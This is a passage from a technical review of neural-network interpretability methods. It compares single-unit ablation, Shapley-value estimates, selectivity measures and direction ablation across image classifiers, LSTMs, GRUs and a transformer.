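$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

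Here *N*! is the number of possible orders, $S_i(R)$ is the set of units already on when unit *i* joins in order *R*, and *v*(*S*) is the performance with only the units in *S* on. In the example, *v* is accuracy above chance.

Two units can be added in only two orders. If either unit is enough for the task, the first one added contributes 50 points and the second contributes nothing. If the task needs both, the second contributes all 50. In both cases, each unit averages 25 points over the two orders.

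The two Shapley values add up to the joint effect of 50 points, as Shapley values always do, but they don't show whether the units replace each other or depend on each other. This can be determined by comparing them with the single ablations. Ablating one unit lowers performance by less than its Shapley value if the two are redundant, and by more if the task needs both.

An exact calculation requires testing every subset of the units. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, could do this for a small network as it played an arcade game. Ten units have 1,024 subsets, but 1,300 units have about 10^391, so researchers with larger networks estimate the values from a random sample of *m* orders of the units. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*,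 report that their method requires *N*²*m* perturbations for *N* units. However, one pass through an order gives a contribution for every unit, so about *Nm* runs can be enough. For 1,300 units and 1,000 orders, that is 1.3 million runs, compared with 1,300 for single ablations. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) proposes a more efficient, adaptive algorithm for the estimate and uses it to find neurons responsible for predictions biased against minorities.

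Besides the number of runs it requires, the Shapley value can be hard to interpret. When units are switched on in random order, on average half of the other units are still off when a given unit joins, and an LSTM in that state may be very unlike the trained one. If accuracy is at chance for most subsets, the Shapley value mainly describes how a badly damaged network recovers. Fakhar and colleagues kept their network stable by retraining its readout weights after each perturbation, but the resulting values partly measure what the remaining units make available to a new readout, as in the sentiment classifier experiments.

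A more practical approach would be to choose ten candidate units and leave all the others on. Testing all 1,024 subsets of these ten takes fewer runs than the 1,300 single ablations that Lakretz and colleagues performed, and it gives the exact values for that group. A ranking by single ablations would not be enough to choose the candidates, because it misses redundant pairs.

Even perfect estimates may reveal many small contributions rather than a few large ones. If 1,300 units shared 50 points equally, each would contribute only about 0.04 points. Hasani and colleagues found that response amplitude declines roughly as 1/*N*, which would also be consistent with a function spread more thinly across larger layers.

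### Selective units in image classifiers

A unit may separate two classes perfectly and still contribute little to the output. The best-known evidence comes from a 2018 study of image classifiers by Morcos and colleagues. They ablated units in a small feed-forward network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10's ten classes of small photographs, and a 50-layer network for the larger ImageNet collection. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a feature map, the output of one detector applied at every position in the image.

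They measured each unit's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all of them. It requires activations that are never negative, so it doesn't suit LSTM hidden states. A sentiment unit with averages of +0.6 and −0.6 would make the denominator zero, whereas AUC would measure its selectivity without difficulty.

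In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage. Depth may explain part of this negative correlation, because selectivity rose with depth while ablations in early layers did more damage. Within the later layers, Morcos and colleagues found no relationship between selectivity and damage. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, and cited the sentiment unit as one example of the field's focus on such units.

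The choice of replacement value also affected their results. Setting feature maps in the CIFAR-10 networks to their own averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. These units are often exactly zero, so zero may be more typical of them than their average. The same could be true of a one-signed LSTM unit that is usually near zero.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure for units that specialise. Their main network recognised 365 kinds of place. Ablating a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. A loss of 23 percentage points in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Ablating a unit that responded to waterfalls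 lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50%.

The worst result among 365 classes will always show some damage. With 200 test images per class, if an ablation randomly changed 5% of the answers, the largest drop would typically be about 5 points. The drops for youth hostels and waterfalls are far too large to be due to chance. They also fit the images that activated the two units.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicts how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is ablated, but found that it predicts the largest loss in any one class reasonably well. A classifier trained on the selectivity scores of units from three networks correctly identified the most damaged class for 38% of the units in two other networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered for most classes, some for specific classes, and some for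 none. Ablating LSTM unit 988 similarly did serious damage only in particular kinds of sentence.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) later changed units' selectivity during training by adding a term to the objective that rewarded or penalised it. Penalising selectivity raised test accuracy by over 2% in one network. In another, the penalty reduced selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, but reducing it nearly to zero lowered accuracy by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

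These experiments show that image classifiers can work well without selective units, but not that a selective unit in an ordinarily trained network is unimportant. The penalty produced different networks, which had learned to classify images without them.

### Weak activity and large contributions

Fakhar and colleagues found a gap between activity and contribution in a recurrent network, which has memory, unlike an image classifier. They used an echo state network, in which training adjusts only the readout weights and the recurrent weights keep their random starting values. The network had 36 units and had to continue a chaotic time series, with each output becoming part of its next input. They calculated a Shapley value for each unit at every time step, using the network's output instead of a performance score.

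Unit 32 barely activated, with values between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet it contributed considerably to the output. The correlation over time between a unit's activity and its contribution was positive for some units, negative for others and near zero for the rest.

Readout weights can explain part of the gap between a unit's activity and its contribution. In this network, the unit with the largest readout weight had a small range of activity and a large range of contribution, while the unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite. But unit 32 would need a readout weight of about 137 to move the output by 1 directly, so indirect effects may also have been important.

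Those effects are difficult to interpret in this experiment. The network takes its own output as input, and a chaotic series magnifies small differences. Removing a unit could therefore change the whole series, and the calculation would count that change as the unit's contribution. The test shows that weak activity is poor evidence that a unit is unimportant, but it does not show that unit 32 supplied much of the signal. Measuring contributions to a single prediction on a fixed input would largely avoid this problem.

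### Why gates favour unit axes

The state of a layer with *N* units is a point in *N*-dimensional space, with one axis for each unit. Ablating units one at a time tests only these *N* axes, so it works best if the network stores separate pieces of information along them.

An LSTM's gates make it useful to store each property in its own unit. In the example from the first section, one unit stores *A* + *B* and another stores *A* − *B*, where *A* and *B* are properties worth 0.4 or −0.4. To keep *A* and forget *B*, the network would have to make both units store *A*. But if *A* is 0.4 and *B* is −0.4, the first unit's value is 0, and no forget gate can turn 0 into 0.4. If each property had its own unit, a forget gate of 1 for *A* and 0 for *B* would be enough. With the mixed units, the network could instead calculate *A* from the two hidden states and write it again, but this requires suitable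 recurrent weights and can introduce error each time the value is rewritten.

The advantage of separate units disappears if the network always keeps and forgets *A* and *B* together. The units that store *A* + *B* and *A* − *B* can then have the same forget gate *f*, and their values become *f*(*A* + *B*) and *f*(*A* − *B*), which preserves the mixture. Gating therefore encourages separate units only for information with different timing. A unit could also store one property in some sentences and another property elsewhere, because its gates can clear it in between. So gating makes a local code more likely but doesn't guarantee that each unit has one function.

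*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports both arrangements in GRUs, the simpler gated networks that had difficulty counting. GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units were trained to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. In the largest networks, different units closed their gates sharply at different positions and kept the values they had then, so each position had its own group of units. In the 64-unit network, the gates of all the units closed gradually and together, so their timing did not separate positions by unit.

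### Several items in one direction

Csordás and colleagues then tested how the networks stored each symbol. They learned a rotation of the hidden state and tried to change symbols by swapping rotated components between two sequences, to find out whether each position had its own set of directions. They also looked for directions that store pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they tested whether a symbol has the same direction at every position, with its magnitude indicating the position. The table shows how often each method produced the intended sequence.

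| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for positions | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Position shown by magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the two smallest networks, only the magnitude method worked. Csordás and colleagues call this way of storing symbols an "onion representation", because the network can recover them only one layer at a time. It outputs the symbol with the largest magnitude, reads that symbol back as input, removes it from the memory, and moves on to the next largest. This saves space, because the network would otherwise have to distinguish 270 directions, one for each of 30 symbols in each of nine positions.

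A single number can illustrate what this would do to an activation distribution. Let $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ be three independent properties, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let a unit store

$$c = a_1 + 0.1\,a_2 + 0.01\,a_3$$

The cell state determines all three properties exactly. Its AUC is 1 for $a_1$, 0.75 for $a_2$ and 0.625 for $a_3$. The histogram would show two main peaks, and a researcher could easily describe the unit as a detector of $a_1$ with some noise. Ablating the unit would remove all three properties. Analyzing a direction instead of a unit would not separate them either, since all three share the same direction.

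An LSTM unit could store this sum if its forget gate stayed at 1 while its input gate took the values 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Csordás and colleagues suspect that LSTMs use similar representations, but they tested only GRUs. They also note that this kind of storage is suited to recalling a sequence in order or in reverse, but not to retrieving memories in an arbitrary order. A language model often needs to know whether the subject is singular or plural without first recalling every later word, so it seems less likely to use this scheme.

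The magnitude method also worked in the largest networks, where each position had its own directions. Csordás and colleagues think the method can imitate the pattern of gates there closely enough to change the symbols, so its success doesn't show that those networks store positions by magnitude.

### An LSTM that plays rock-paper-scissors

*LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* (Stepanik, 2023) describes an LSTM in which single units seemed unreadable. The data came from 100 people who played rock-paper-scissors against a computer program in blocks of 40 rounds. The program played each block at one of three levels of reasoning. At level 0, it chose moves with fixed probabilities. At level 1, it chose the best response to a level-0 player, and at level 2, the best response to a level-1 player. It also occasionally moved at random.

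An LSTM with 50 units learned to predict the program's next move from the previous rounds. Excluding the random moves, it was right 92% of the time on test data, compared with 33% for guessing. It did not receive the program's level during this training.

Stepanik then trained a small classifier for each round to recover the level from the 50 hidden states. The classifiers were uncertain in the first round but correct in over 99% of test cases within a few rounds. When Stepanik joined the start of one block to the end of another in which the program played at a different level, the classifiers briefly became uncertain and then identified the new level. Classifiers could also recover the level from the cell states and the gates.

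Plots of the individual hidden states, by contrast, showed "no obvious order". Stepanik concluded that combinations of units encode the level. This is plausible, but plots are a weak way to check whether any of the 50 units encodes the level by itself. Calculating an AUC for each unit at each of the three levels would give 150 numbers, and could reveal a selective unit that the plots over time did not show.

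A second problem is that the classifiers had their own hidden layer. If the LSTM only stored recent moves, a classifier might compute the level from them even though the LSTM never did. Applying the same classifiers to an LSTM with random weights would show how much the classifiers can compute on their own. Stepanik also did not ablate any units, so we don't know whether the LSTM used the level to predict moves, or whether ablating one unit would have been enough to disrupt this.

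### Removing a direction instead of a unit

If combinations of units carry the information, researchers can ablate a direction. For a direction *u* of length 1, this replaces the hidden states *h* with

$$h' = h - (u\cdot h)\,u$$

where *u*·*h* is the amount of *h* that lies along *u*. If *u* is a unit's own axis, this is the same as setting that unit to zero. With the values *A* + *B* and *A* − *B*, removing the direction that weights both units equally leaves *B* and −*B*, so *A* disappears completely and *B* survives. Ablating only the first unit leaves *A* − *B*, which still contains both properties.

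In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) makes a strong case for ablating directions. Oskin trained a transformer with 125 million parameters rather than an LSTM. Some of its feed-forward units multiply two values between 0 and 1, so that each unit represents a statement such as "*A* and *B*" or "*A* but not *B*". This makes a few of the units readable. One distinguishes common function words and punctuation from content words such as names.

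Ablating this unit, or reversing its *B* value, changed the next-word predictions by less than 0.001 nats. A nat is the unit of the loss −ln *p*, so this is a change of about 0.1% in the probability of the correct word. Oskin then removed the direction that separates function words from content words from the output of the whole layer. This increased the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. The factor was 228 for the direction of another readable unit, which responds at sentence boundaries.

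Oskin argues that many units carry each feature, so removing one unit hardly matters, while removing the feature's direction removes the feature from all of them. On this view, a readable unit's activity is good evidence that the network is using a feature, even if the network can do without that unit. Ablating single units would then systematically understate the feature's importance.

Ablations of larger groups also suggest redundancy. Removing all the logical units from one layer at a time produced 12 increases in loss that added up to about 3.5 nats, while removing them from every layer at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats. However, removing the same number of randomly chosen ordinary units raised it by 4.63 nats, so most of the 5.16-nat increase was not specific to the logical units.

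The factors of 148 and 228 are harder to interpret than they look, because the comparison doesn't account for how much variance each direction carries. The layer's output has 768 dimensions, so a random direction carries about 0.13% of the variance on average. Ablating a direction that carried 20% would remove about 154 times as much, and could do far more damage for that reason alone. The location of the damage is more informative, because it was concentrated where the features should matter. The damage was 1.6 times as large at function words for the function-word direction, and 4.2 times as large at sentence boundaries for the sentence-boundary direction. Comparing each direction with others of equal variance would make the case much stronger.

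The transformer's design may also make single units less important than in an LSTM. Each of its feed-forward layers has 3,072 units that write to the same 768 numbers, so many units must write in overlapping directions. In an LSTM, each unit's hidden state is a separate number that the rest of the network reads. Several LSTM units can still carry the same information, but the design doesn't force them to overlap.

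In an LSTM, a direction removed from the cell state at one step can reappear at the next, because the forget gates scale each unit separately. Suppose two units have cell states of 1 and −1, so their component along the direction that weights both equally is zero. If their forget gates are 1 and 0.5, the cell states become 1 and −0.5, and the component is no longer zero. It may now contain different information from what was removed. A single unit doesn't have this problem, since a cell state of zero stays at zero until the unit writes something new.

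Zhou and colleagues compared ablating single units in image classifiers with removing random directions from the activations. To remove a direction, they rotated the activations at random, set one rotated component to zero, and rotated the result back. Ablating units damaged specific classes more, so the units were more specialised than arbitrary combinations of units. The same comparison on agreement sentences could help to decide whether units in an LSTM language model are also more specialised than random directions.

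The evidence from recurrent networks doesn't consistently favour directions. In the Sokoban network, changing the plan channels directly worked better than changing the activations along the directions that the probes learned. But a probe learns the direction that best predicts a move, which may differ from the one the network uses, so a better choice of direction might have worked as well as changing the channels.
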